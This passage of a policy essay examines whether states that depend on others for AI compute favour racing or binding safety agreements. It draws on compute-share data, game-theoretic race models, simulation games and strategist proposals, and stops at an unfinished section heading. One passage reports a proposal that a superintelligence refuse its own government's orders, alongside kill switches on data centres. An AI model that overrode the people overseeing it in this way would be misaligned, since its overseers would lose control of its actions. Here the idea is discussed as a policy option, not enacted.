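# Do states that depend on others for AI computing power push toward racing or toward international AI safety agreements?

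## Who depends on whom for computing power, and what would count as an answer

Compute is the computing power, mainly advanced AI chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI. Companies in the United States and China hold most of it. Almost every other state is compute-dependent, meaning it could not train a frontier model (one of the most capable AI models at a given time) without chips, data centres or models controlled by another state or its companies.

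Depending on others for computing power could push a government toward either racing or safety agreements. A state with no chance of winning a race to more capable AI has reason to want the race slowed. It might welcome a binding safety regime, meaning an international agreement that legally obliges its members to limit or check dangerous AI development. But it also has reason to fear that its supplier will cut it off. It may then build its own systems, play suppliers against each other, and reject limits that would make its inferior position permanent. Finding out which effect is stronger requires first establishing who depends on whom, for what, and which government actions would count as evidence either way.

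### What a frontier model takes

Developers train a model by running an enormous number of calculations for weeks on thousands of chips working together. Serving the finished model to users also takes chips, though older ones are often good enough. According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. Nvidia's H100, the company's flagship of 2022, launched at about $34,000. A hundred thousand of them would therefore cost $3.4 billion, excluding buildings, and at roughly 1,000 watts each they would draw 100 megawatts before cooling. Epoch AI estimates that the median leading chip drops out of frontier training 3.9 years after its release, with individual designs lasting between 2.3 and 4.5 years, so a government that buys a cluster of newly released chips can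 expect roughly four years at the frontier.

Spending on computing power also keeps growing. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts compute and infrastructure spending by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Few governments could spend that much every quarter, and those that could would have to wait for chips, since the heads of most large AI companies say they cannot buy as many as they want.

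The best current figures on where the chips go come from customs records. Nearly all advanced AI chips pass through Taiwan for packaging, the last stage of manufacture, and so appear in trade data. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for everyone else. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese press report on the same data, puts the American share of new compute in the first half of 2026 at 78%, so the gap is widening. It also explains that some counts overstate China's share of compute because China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but many are weaker models.

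The figures for China are the least certain. Liang (2026), in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers*, finds only three Chinese sites among the 60 or so largest in operation or under construction, but staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat counts of Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds because so much of the country's infrastructure is opaque. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's median estimate is that the equivalent of 660,000 H100s had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total compute. Still, no plausible correction to China's share would change the position of Brazil or Poland much. Even Europe as a whole has relatively little computing power. The Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, notes that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres together appear to contain less computing power than one cluster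 that Amazon and Anthropic share.

China is itself short of chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. But Chinese firms train strong models of their own and sell cloud services abroad, so for most purposes China, like the United States, is a state that others depend on.

### Where the data centres stand, who runs them, who makes the chips

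*Scarcity, Sovereignty, Strategy* (Ranjan and Hawkins, 2025) separates three kinds of dependence that a single national share of computing power doesn't distinguish: where data centres are located, who owns them, and who makes the chips inside them. A state that is well placed on one of these can still depend entirely on other countries for another.

The best-known map of where AI computing power is located, *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024), describes October 2023 and is now dated. It counts "cloud regions", the clusters of data centres that a provider rents out under the name of a nearby city. Three American providers (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) and three Chinese ones (Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent) had 187 regions in 39 countries. The paper also lists which Nvidia chips customers could rent in each region. Besides the United States and China, 15 countries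 and territories offered the A100 or H100, then the best chips for training. These are the "Compute North". Another 13, the "Compute South", offered nothing better than the V100 of 2017, which is adequate for running models but slow for training them. All remaining countries, a few rich ones and most poor ones, had no AI chips in the public cloud and formed the "Compute Desert".

The categories matter for governance because a state can most easily enforce its rules within its own territory. A Compute North government could demand an audit before a developer starts training in a local data centre. A Compute South government can decide which finished systems run locally but has little influence over how developers build them. A Compute Desert government lacks both powers, although Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that a rich one may have diplomatic influence or the money to build data centres.

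The census counted regions, not chips, and left out private clusters and Google's own processors. Some entries are also out of date. It placed the United Arab Emirates, which had three cloud regions but none of the listed chips in them, in the Desert, whereas the Carnegie Endowment now describes Gulf states offering energy and capital to attract AI developers. The broad picture has held up better. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, counts 32 countries with data centres fit for advanced AI development and more than 150 with none. The census also placed Taiwan, where most of the world's leading AI chips are made, in the Compute South, which is a reason to be cautious about judging a country's power by the data centres on its territory.

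Who operates a data centre also matters, because states claim authority over their own companies abroad as well as over their own territory. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American law enforcement obtain warrants for data that American companies hold anywhere in the world. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) searched 193 countries to measure how far this reach extends. They catalogued 775 existing or planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operate 18% of the projects by number but 48% by investment value, a proxy for computing capacity. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of value rises to 56%. Chinese companies account for 5% of total value, and the researchers could confirm a domestic operator for only 11%.

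Richardson and colleagues then estimate that Washington has possible legal leverage over about 76% of the world's compute, by adding the 54% of capacity located in the United States to the 48% of the rest that American firms operate (0.54 + 0.46 × 0.48). They acknowledge that the number is rough. They found no operator for 36% of the investment value, and Chinese projects are probably under-reported. Their search question for each country also asked about "partnerships with large companies", which may have biased the sample toward deals with the American cloud giants. It is therefore fair to read the 48% as about half, with a wide margin of error. Legal leverage is also weaker than control, because whether a government can compel anything depends on the company's cooperation, the host state and existing agreements.

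Even so, the finding affects how to interpret a treaty signature. Data-centre operators could keep records of who trains what, check developers' promises and enforce limits. A state whose largest data centres have American operators might therefore be subject to limits that Washington adopts, even if that state never agreed to them. Its consent would matter less than the data centres' location suggests, and its signature would reveal less about what it wanted.

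Almost every state depends on others for chips. Epoch AI attributes over 66% of the AI computing capacity in use at the end of 2025 to Nvidia's designs. One company, TSMC, fabricates nearly all leading chips, mostly in Taiwan. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. A single Dutch firm, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest features onto silicon. Each of these steps is a chokepoint because few firms or states can perform it. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed graphics chips in every AI project where they could identify the chips, regardless of who owned or ran the site.

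A government does not automatically control a chokepoint because the firm that holds it is in its country. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, divide the supply chain into 137 elements and record, for each country, which ones its firms supply and which take place on its soil. Swiss firms supply nine elements, but only one takes place in Switzerland. Vietnamese firms supply one, while four take place in Vietnam. In their view, neither kind of link establishes government control. The Dutch government has leverage through ASML to the extent that it can license or refuse exports and hold its position when Washington wants a different one, which the history of chip export controls has tested.

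### Three groups of dependent states

For the question of racing or restraint, dependent states differ most in what they could give up and what they could withhold from others.

| Group | Examples | What a commitment could cost it |
|---|---|---|
| Far behind, without leverage | Most of the Compute Desert | Income from hosting other people's data centres |
| Close enough to try to catch up | France, the United Kingdom, India | A national attempt at frontier models |
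| Holders of a chokepoint | The Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan | Sales of machines, chips, memory or materials |

*The Great AI Game*, a paper from the Austrian institute oiip, argues that no state other than the United States and China can realistically secure every layer of AI for itself, however much it spends, so calling the catch-up states "close enough" is generous. A country still counts as one if its government could reasonably believe a serious attempt worthwhile, perhaps with imported chips. The groups also overlap. Japan and South Korea both have the industry to attempt models of their own, but they belong with the chokepoint states because a place in the chip supply chain is rarer than the ability to make such an attempt. Taiwan is also an awkward case because it is not a member of the United Nations and most multilateral treaties are closed to it. It would probably have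 to take part in any regime through its own export law.

A dependent government can respond in five broad ways. It can build its own capacity, as governments try to do through "sovereign AI" programmes, which aim to give them ownership or control of some of their chips, data centres, data or models. It can align itself with one supplier and hope for good treatment. It can keep ties with rival suppliers so that no single one can cut it off. It can pool money and machines with other states. Or it can seek common rules that also bind the leaders in AI. The case for building is partly defensive. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a scenario exercise, argues that foreign governments and companies will hesitate to cut off a continent that owns a meaningful share of world compute.

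States can combine several responses to dependence, and some already do. The Tony Blair Institute's *Technological Chokepoints* advises middle powers, states with real economic or diplomatic weight that cannot match the two leaders in AI, to decide item by item where to build leverage, where to rely on outsiders and where to keep their options open. LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that European states funded jointly, combines building with pooling, and its 11,912 graphics chips were designed by an American company, AMD. Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators in Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia, which looks like hedging, though it may only reflect who offered the better price. Norway also requires data-centre operators to register with the government and give basic details of their capabilities and workloads. An international system of checks could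 draw on rules like this.

This makes the evidence harder to interpret. A government that spends heavily on chips may be racing, in the sense of accepting less safety to reach more capable AI before its rivals, or it may want enough computing power to run its hospitals if a supplier withdraws. Similarly, a minister who calls for global rules may also be funding a frontier AI laboratory at home.

### Telling support from talk

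Here, a state supports international AI safety agreements only if it makes a commitment that is legally binding, that others can check, and that requires it to give something up. This is a deliberately demanding definition, stricter than counting speeches or votes. Declarations can make later treaties easier to reach, but a government can abandon a declaration without breaking the law, so signing one is weak evidence of how that government would act under pressure.

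Compute is easier to check than most other inputs to AI, because large training runs need large buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity. Dependence could make checking easier, since a foreign operator or chip supplier may have its own records. But a state may resent a check that only its supplier can perform, and an agreement that leaves all inspections to American cloud companies would require a good deal of trust.

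The condition that separates states most sharply is whether a promise makes them give up something they could otherwise do. Suppose a country in the Compute Desert, with no large data centre and no prospect of affording one, promises never to train a frontier model. Even if the promise is sincere, we learn almost nothing from it about whether dependence produces restraint, because the government would have behaved the same way without promising anything. Statistical work on nuclear treaties has a similar selection problem, in which the states that sign are those that never wanted the thing they renounce. Such promises still have some value, because every signature closes off one more place where a developer might go to escape the rules. Epoch AI also finds that the computation a dollar buys doubles about every two and a half years, so a promise that restricts nothing today could bind in a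 decade.

The most revealing commitment therefore differs for each group. A catch-up state gives something up when it halts or caps its own programme. Chokepoint states do so when they lose a sale by withholding machines or memory from a customer who breaks the rules. Even a state far behind can make a sacrifice, by admitting inspectors or turning away a lucrative data centre. States may also make such sacrifices under pressure, when a supplier makes restraint a condition of access. Dependence would still have led to agreement, but the agreement would probably last only as long as the dependence.

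Defection means refusing, leaving or secretly breaking an agreement whose limits others keep. Applied to compute, it would include:

- staying outside the regime while pursuing the development that it limits;
- withdrawing once a national programme comes within reach of the limits;
- training above the limits in secret, or hiding chips from inspectors;
- selling chips, memory or chipmaking machines to a developer under sanction, or letting them pass through to one;
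- hosting training that other members forbid.

Hosting deserves the most attention because it is open even to states that could never race on their own. A developer that cannot train at home can rent computing power in a more permissive country, which collects the revenue. The practical obstacles are small, since most frontier developers already use chips they do not own, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. There is also a partial legal precedent. Current American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to use cloud compute outside China, subject to sanctions screening and limits on end use, according to Epoch AI. This breaks no agreement, but it shows how easily a developer can train its models abroad. A country with cheap electricity and no AI industry might therefore damage a safety regime more than a middle power with a mediocre national model.

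Some actions that look like defiance are not on the list. A government has not defected if it builds a national data centre but stays below the limits, buys from both American and Chinese firms, or votes against a weak declaration because it wants a stronger text.

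## What formal models and simulated games predict for states that are behind

Whether a state that is behind in AI gains more from racing or from restraint depends partly on what the leading states do. Game theorists study such problems by reducing them to a few players, a few choices and a payoff for each outcome. They then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could do better by changing only its own choice. Researchers can use these models to see how a follower's incentives change as the gap widens and which assumptions the answer depends on, but not to predict what India or France will do.

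### Why close rivals cut safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work builds on. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is capability minus safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, everyone suffers a disaster.

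A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity", which runs from 0 (it doesn't mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose the teams can see each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety s. The follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of the same amount. If it accepts defeat, its expected payoff is (1 − enmity) × s. The two payoffs are equal when s = Δ/enmity, which is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake. With enmity at 1 and a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. A lead of 0.8 lowers that chance to 20%. The follower loses in both cases, but the closer it is to the leader, the greater the risk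 to everyone.

In this model, adding competitors raises the average risk of disaster. With enmity at 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, the risk is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. But the leader responds only to the runner-up, so an entrant far behind the top two does not change the risk. On this model, a middling national AI programme is wasteful but not dangerous unless it gets close to the top two.

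### When a follower would rather pause

Armstrong and colleagues gave nobody the option of stopping, and no disaster in their model is worse than a hated rival's victory. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, changed both assumptions. Two states compete to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all domains, and each either races or pauses. Four quantities determine what they do:

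- the capability gap, Δ, between the leader and the follower;
- the winner's advantage, W, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the loser gets nothing);
- the cost of losing control of the AI, C, measured against the value of a safe win, so that at C = 1 a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good;
- technological uncertainty, σ, which makes the result of the race less predictable as it rises.

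A state that pauses has a safety level, s, of 1. A state that races has an s of 0.85, meaning that if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. Roussel and colleagues base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, which they acknowledge are uncertain. When both states pause, the leader's chance of winning is P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). The follower keeps some chance of winning because a pause in this model is a temporary halt to maximise safety, and the contest continues. A state that races while its rival pauses gains the equivalent of 0.15 in capability.

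The four quantities determine which of four "worlds" the states are in. In Safe Harmony, both pause because the harm from a catastrophe would outweigh the possible gains from racing. In Preemption, both race because each fears the other's victory more than a catastrophe. In Trust, each pauses only if it can count on the other to pause. In Subversion, the leader pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the follower races because it sees a chance to overtake.

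According to the appendix, if the leader pauses, a follower prefers to pause too when C is above W/(1 − s) × (1 − e^(−B)) × P − 1, where B is (1 − s)/σ. If the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1, this threshold is about 5.18 × P − 1. The table applies this formula and the paper's others to a near follower and a distant one.

| | Near follower (Δ = 0.05) | Distant follower (Δ = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
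| Its chance of winning if both pause | 38% | 5% |
| Its chance if it races and the leader pauses | 73% | 18% |
| C above which it prefers a pause | 2.2 | 3.9 |
| Outcome below that C | Both race | The leader pauses, the follower races |
| Outcome just above that C | Both pause or both race, depending on trust | Both pause |

The distant follower is harder to persuade not to race. Racing roughly doubles the near follower's chance of winning but nearly quadruples the distant follower's, and the distant follower gives up little by racing because it would almost certainly lose otherwise. However, its racing is less dangerous to everyone else. When near rivals both race, the chance of catastrophe is 15% whoever wins. When a distant follower races alone, it can cause a catastrophe only if it wins, so the chance is about 3%.

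I would not conclude from this that the states furthest behind are the most likely to race, because the model assumes racing costs nothing. At Δ = 1, even a follower with no fear of catastrophe (C = 0) would raise its expected payoff by only about 0.0001 by racing, or 0.01% of the value of a safe win. No government would buy billions of dollars' worth of chips for so small a gain. The result applies better to a country such as France or India if it has already paid for a serious attempt and then finds itself well behind.

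If σ doubles to 0.2, the thresholds fall to about 1.0 and 1.9, so followers are easier to bring into an agreement while nobody is sure how to build superintelligence. If a pause froze the leader's position and left the follower no chance of winning, the threshold would rise to about 5.7, however far behind the follower was. A state that takes the danger seriously could therefore still reasonably object to an agreement because it would make its inferiority permanent.

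Nobody knows what value governments assign to C. Roussel and colleagues argue that this value is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls and the first AI safety summits, but none of this evidence quantifies it. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which in October 2025 published a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it can be built safely.

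### What the follower knows, and how much it minds losing

Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know more about one another. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) showed that this depends on how "decisive" the race is, meaning how much a small lead improves the chance of winning. When states know only their own capability, weak states take the biggest risks, because strong states can give up some of their advantage for safety. When states also know their rival's capability, both take fewer risks if the gap is wide and more if it is narrow. Sharing this information is therefore safer on average than keeping it secret, except in very decisive races. In their main example, sharing and secrecy are equally dangerous at a decisiveness of 6, where a net lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance of winning.

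Emery-Xu and colleagues' best illustration is the missile race of the late 1950s. Soviet leaders boasted about their arsenal, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States believed it was behind and built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The researchers chose their cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test it. One of the cases, the restraint of most states without nuclear weapons, also has other explanations.

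Still, the distinction between hidden and visible gaps is useful here, because customs records and large data centres make a shortage of compute hard to miss. A government that can see it has a hundredth of the leader's chips has less reason to gamble than one that suspects it is nearly level. This effect would be weaker if a better algorithm could make up for missing chips, since algorithms are much easier to hide.

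The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) adds time to the model. In each period, a state can deploy a technology it only partly understands or wait until it has learned to use it more safely. While behind, a state risks deploying only if it is very hostile to the leader and its less advanced technology has a decent chance of succeeding. Otherwise, it waits unless it catches up. A hostile follower that catches up may become more careful, because it can then get the same performance at lower risk. Closing a gap can therefore reduce the danger, contrary to what Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests.

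Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can lead a follower to deploy it. In one of their examples, with enmity at 0.3, the follower can hold back from deploying its best technology if doing so carries a risk of disaster just above 17%. If that risk falls slightly below 17%, the follower deploys, and the overall risk of disaster rises.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* disagrees with Roussel and colleagues about distant followers because it makes a different assumption about who can cause a catastrophe. In Roussel and colleagues' model only the winner can, so a follower that is unlikely to win is also unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a failed attempt can also end in disaster, which gives a weak state a reason not to try. I find this second assumption more realistic for a badly run programme with dangerous models, but less realistic for one that never gets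 near the frontier.

Enmity, meaning how bad a state thinks it would be for the other side to win, may matter more than either. Stafford and colleagues think the United Kingdom would be unlikely to trade safety for speed to catch up with the United States on a new weapon, but that Russia might. Most compute-dependent states that could attempt a frontier model are closer to Britain's position than to Russia's. But an ally that has just lost access to American models may come to think an American win would be worse than it had assumed.

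### When a larger catastrophe does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe no longer deters governments once a race is under way, whereas Roussel and colleagues' work implies that enough fear will eventually make them pause. Tan's model has two players with AI close to deployment. The prize is V, deploying costs I, the AI is safe with probability π, and each player loses D in a catastrophe. If the winner takes everything, the player who deploys first can expect πV − (1 − π)D − I, and the player who waits can expect −(1 − π)D. The catastrophe term is the same in both payoffs, so each player deploys whenever πV exceeds I, however large D is.

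When I = 1, π = 0.8 and D = 10, deploying has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 3.75, but each player will deploy once it is worth 1.25, to stop the other from getting there first. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Raising D to 100 moves the upper value to 26.25 and leaves the lower one unchanged, so a worse catastrophe only widens the range in which the players act against their own interests.

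The algebra is right, but it depends on the assumption that if one player waits, the other will deploy immediately and at the same risk. That could describe two superpowers that are almost level, but not a compute-dependent state with nothing to deploy. If a follower's restraint gave the leader time to make its AI safer, the risk would differ between the two cases, so D would not cancel.

Tan contrasts this result with a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which the players decide before the race begins. In that model, mutual restraint is stable if the expected harm from misaligned AI is greater than the advantage of moving first. Together, the two models suggest that followers are easier to recruit into an agreement early, before their own programmes are close to producing anything.

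### What a supplier would change

In all these models the follower owns its capability, whereas a compute-dependent state could be cut off by its supplier. The formula from Roussel and colleagues can give a rough idea of the difference this makes. Racing gains a follower 0.15 of capability. If its supplier would cut it off if it raced, and only then, and the cutoff would reduce its capability by the same amount, racing would gain it nothing, and it would pause even if it had no fear of catastrophe.

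If the follower expects to lose its supply whatever it does, dependence makes it less willing to pause. A near follower that loses 0.25 moves from Δ = 0.05 to Δ = 0.3, which raises the C at which it would accept a pause from 2.2 to 3.9. Dependence favours restraint when restraint secures access. Real cutoffs are messier, since chips already delivered keep working and a second supplier may step in, but I think the distinction would hold in a more careful model.

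Besides threatening a cutoff, a leader can influence a follower through an access-for-restraint bargain, in which the follower gives up a dangerous capability in return for guaranteed access to the technology's benefits. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), another working paper, models a similar deal. The follower stops its own research, and for each new discovery the leader makes, the leader gives the follower an older one, which keeps the gap between them constant. If either side breaks the deal, the race resumes.

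Whether the leader and the follower can agree depends on the gap between them. In one example, a follower one discovery behind would rather race. If it is two discoveries behind, both sides accept the deal, but if it is three or more behind, the leader no longer feels threatened enough to share. In other cases, where ordinary AI advances bring smaller benefits, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without being offered anything. This is bad news for most compute-dependent states, because the leader may gain very little from their restraint.

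Paying the follower not to race often fails where sharing knowledge with it works. The leader gets further ahead while it pays, so it has less and less reason to keep paying. The follower expects this and refuses the deal at the start. Shared knowledge keeps the follower close enough to resume racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. Stafford and Trager mention in a footnote that the leader could instead let the follower use the technology remotely without learning how it works. For a compute-dependent state, I suspect remote access would be more like money than knowledge, because the leader could end it at any time and the state would be no better able to race afterwards.

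The race models also give a rough idea of how much a follower would want. If a catastrophe is only as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1), Roussel and colleagues' formula implies that the near follower would agree to pause when losing safely is worth at least 38% as much as winning, and the distant follower when it is worth at least 59%. In Tan's example with D = 10, the suicide region closes when the second player gets 40% of the prize. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) extends Armstrong and colleagues' model and reaches a similar conclusion about companies. If firms pledge half of the winner's profits to causes they all value fully, enmity halves and the leader can choose twice as much safety. These numbers are not forecasts, but they suggest that cheap access to a chatbot would not be enough for a state with a real chance of catching up.

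There is less research on the supply of compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) examines how competitors' safety spending changes when the price of compute changes or when one of them gets a subsidy. Among equal competitors, more expensive compute improves safety only if performance scales up faster than safety does. Subsidising a competitor that is much more safety-conscious than the others typically helps, but subsidising one that is only slightly more so often makes things worse. Supplying a well-meaning ally with cheap chips could therefore backfire. The findings on price may not apply to export controls, which single out particular countries and can come with conditions, whereas a price rise affects everyone who buys compute.

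Some models have more than two players. In a three-player version, Stafford and colleagues found that two leaders and one follower can be the safest arrangement when hostility and the performance of the less advanced technology are both intermediate. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates populations of 100 to about 1,000 developers who either follow safety precautions or ignore them. Unsafe behaviour became much less common when a few developers had many connections and most had few. The compute supply chain has a similar structure, but the connections in the simulation represent competition and influence, and no developer can cut another off.

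No published model seems to include a player whose inputs another player can withdraw. Adding one would introduce choices that two-player models cannot represent. A dependent state could keep two suppliers, which would weaken each one's threat to cut it off. It could back one superpower and hope to be treated well if that superpower wins, which some strategists call the "Vassal's Wager". A state that controls a chokepoint, such as the Netherlands, could widen the gap between the leaders by refusing to sell chipmaking machines to one of them. Stafford and colleagues discuss outside powers helping or hindering a leader like this, and warn against relying on it. In their model, a wider gap makes a follower that is already far behind more cautious, but it can make a capable and hostile one more reckless.

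### Role-playing the race

Role-playing exercises can include choices that are hard to put into equations. In Intelligence Rising, the best-known exercise about AI, teams make decisions for governments and companies as AI advances, and facilitators rule on the results. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. International agreements came up repeatedly in these games, as did challenges to their stability.

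The main teams represent the United States, China and leading AI companies, so the games offer little evidence about how players would act as Brazil or Poland. The 43 games also can't provide a probability that states will agree, because they all used variations on one design, the facilitators decided what was possible, and the players did not have to face voters or pay for chips. If most games had ended in a treaty, the result might have reflected the rules and the participants more than how governments behave.

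Simulated games are better at revealing moves that formal models leave out. Cybersecurity was another recurring theme in Intelligence Rising, and it matters for states that are behind because a state that steals a trained AI model needs only enough chips to run it, not enough to train one.

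## What strategists say dependent states will do, and what treaty designs offer them

Strategists who advise compute-dependent states consider moves that the formal models leave out, such as withholding chipmaking machines or forming a bloc against both superpowers. They disagree about which moves a government should choose, and therefore about whether dependence leads to international safety agreements. Their work is reasoning and advice, not a record of what governments have done, and much of it comes from organisations that want a particular outcome.

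### The case that dependence favours a ban

The argument for a ban starts from the premise that once AI does most AI research, whoever has the best system will also improve it fastest, and their lead will grow until no other state can resist them. A middle power can't win that race or stop it alone, so it has to live with the outcome, whether one superpower dominates the world, somebody loses control of a superintelligence, or the losing side starts a war while it still can.

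Weaker states have traditionally chosen a protector. Advocates of a ban on superintelligence think the AI version, the "Vassal's Wager", is a bad bet because the protector has to win the race, keep control of its AI and avoid a major war along the way. If a government puts those chances at 60%, 85% and 85%, which are illustrative but not pessimistic figures, the chance of all three is about 43%. The protector would then decide how to treat its ally, and the ally could do nothing if it decided badly. On this reasoning, most middle powers would be better off if nobody, including their own protector, built superintelligence.

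The weakest step in the argument is the claim that a lead must keep growing. If followers can copy or steal the leader's advances, or if progress levels off before AI automates research, being behind is tolerable, just as most countries buy their airliners abroad without losing their independence. The ban's advocates concede that the future is harder to predict if progress levels off, but reply that weaker AI could still bring new weapons, mass manipulation and an extreme concentration of power.

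A government can also want a ban but be unwilling to make the sacrifices it would require. Two AI safety organisations, Conjecture and ControlAI, have designed a coalition to overcome this problem. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, rejects their plan in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* but credits the organisations with being honest about what a ban would take.

The agreement would take effect only once its members had at least 20% of world GDP and 20% of world population, so early signatories would not have to confront a superpower on their own. Members would then stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. A state that crossed agreed red lines in AI research would face targeted sanctions, then embargoes, then complete economic isolation. All members would escalate together, which would spread any retaliation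 among them. In extreme cases, they could treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. The planners hope that each new member would make it harder to stay outside, until either superpower could isolate the other by joining.

The population condition is harder to meet than the GDP condition. The European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together produce well over a fifth of world output but have less than a tenth of the world's people. The coalition would therefore need India or several other large developing countries. It would also need the chokepoint states, because an export ban on AI hardware would have little effect unless it covered Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips. All the chokepoint states rely on the United States for their defence.

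That reliance looks like the plan's weakest point. Members may promise to share the losses from retaliation, but Washington can deal with them one at a time and offer good terms to whoever leaves first. Supporters of the plan reply that the agreement could impose heavy penalties for leaving, and that it would be hard to bribe a government that expects superintelligence to end its existence as a state. The second reply is better, but it rests more on what governments believe about superintelligence than on their dependence on others. In Roussel and colleagues' model, this means the coalition needs members that give great weight to avoiding catastrophe. A superpower that thought superintelligence was only a few years away might also accept almost any economic loss to get it, and the planners concede that even complete isolation might not stop such a superpower.

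### Whether middle powers can influence Washington

Leicht doubts that middle powers can change what American developers do, whether through their own laws or through a coalition. In Leicht's view, foreign regulation works best while politicians are not paying attention. The EU's data-protection law, the GDPR, may have succeeded because technocrats got companies used to complying before much opposition had formed. AI is now far too prominent for that. The US government watches for foreign rules that bind American companies, and a developer that finds a European requirement burdensome can ask it to intervene. Leicht calls the coalition "an all-in strategy with no off-ramps" and expects large rewards for members that defect.

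This objection is more about a dependent government's power than its motives. Such a government could want a ban and still refuse to make sacrifices for one, because it expects the sacrifices to achieve nothing.

The objection is weakest on the chip supply chain. Leicht accepts that states with a substantial place in it have real leverage over AI development, but thinks using it would be economic suicide. *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht's essay on how middle powers misjudge AI, describes a Dutch ban on exports of ASML's machines as a desperate move that might still appeal to a government left behind. Other governments might tax or regulate AI until it earned less abroad, sabotage data centres, or accept Chinese infrastructure on poor terms. So dependence could still lead states to try to slow AI down, but they would do it late, with little left to lose, and probably by cutting off supplies instead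 of negotiating a treaty.

Leicht thinks dependent states would act late because their governments underestimate how fast AI is improving. The main evidence in *The Awareness Gap* is that an American plan to ration chip exports by country drew little public reaction, but this is weak evidence because diplomats may have complained in private. Leicht also predicted that no single piece of news would make middle powers realize how fast AI is improving. That has looked doubtful since June 2026, when Washington temporarily cut off foreign access to leading American models. However, a government that understands the pace of AI progress could as easily conclude that it needs more chips as that it needs a treaty.

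Leicht himself advises allies to become useful to the United States. In an interview with Tom Reed recorded that month, he proposed that American companies build the frontier models while allies provide components, advanced manufacturing and data centres. Each side would then lose something if the relationship broke down. If that failed, the allies could build a frontier model together, though Leicht thinks they probably won't. Caffarra (2026) objects in *"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* that tying European industry to American AI companies would only deepen Europe's dependence. Leicht grants part of this, since the United States would still have more leverage and an incentive to rebuild the same industries at home.

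A more confrontational version from the research organisation Forethought advises the United Kingdom, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to help the United States beat China, but to demand in return access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. If Washington refused, they would sell their chips and chipmaking equipment to China instead. They could strengthen their position by hosting data centres, investing in AI companies and using American AI so widely that cutting them off would be costly for its developers. Forethought does not recommend that they build their own frontier models.

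Once the United States had superintelligence, it might no longer need its allies and could break this bargain. Forethought suggests two safeguards. Allies could demand "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access. They could also insist that American superintelligence refuse to help the United States crush other countries, even if its own government ordered it to. Forethought admits that Americans might think the second idea insane and that allies would struggle to verify it.

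The plan includes a demand for a pause if the United States seems to be heading for total dominance, so in principle the same leverage could serve a safety agreement. In practice, a government that has just secured good access by threatening to withhold chips has less reason to risk that access by asking for restraint. Allies pursuing access would also benefit from the rivalry with China, because that rivalry is why Washington needs them. If the superpowers agreed to stop racing, most allies would have less to offer. Chokepoint states would lose the least, since enforcing the halt would still require controlling chips.

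### How the answer changes with the technology

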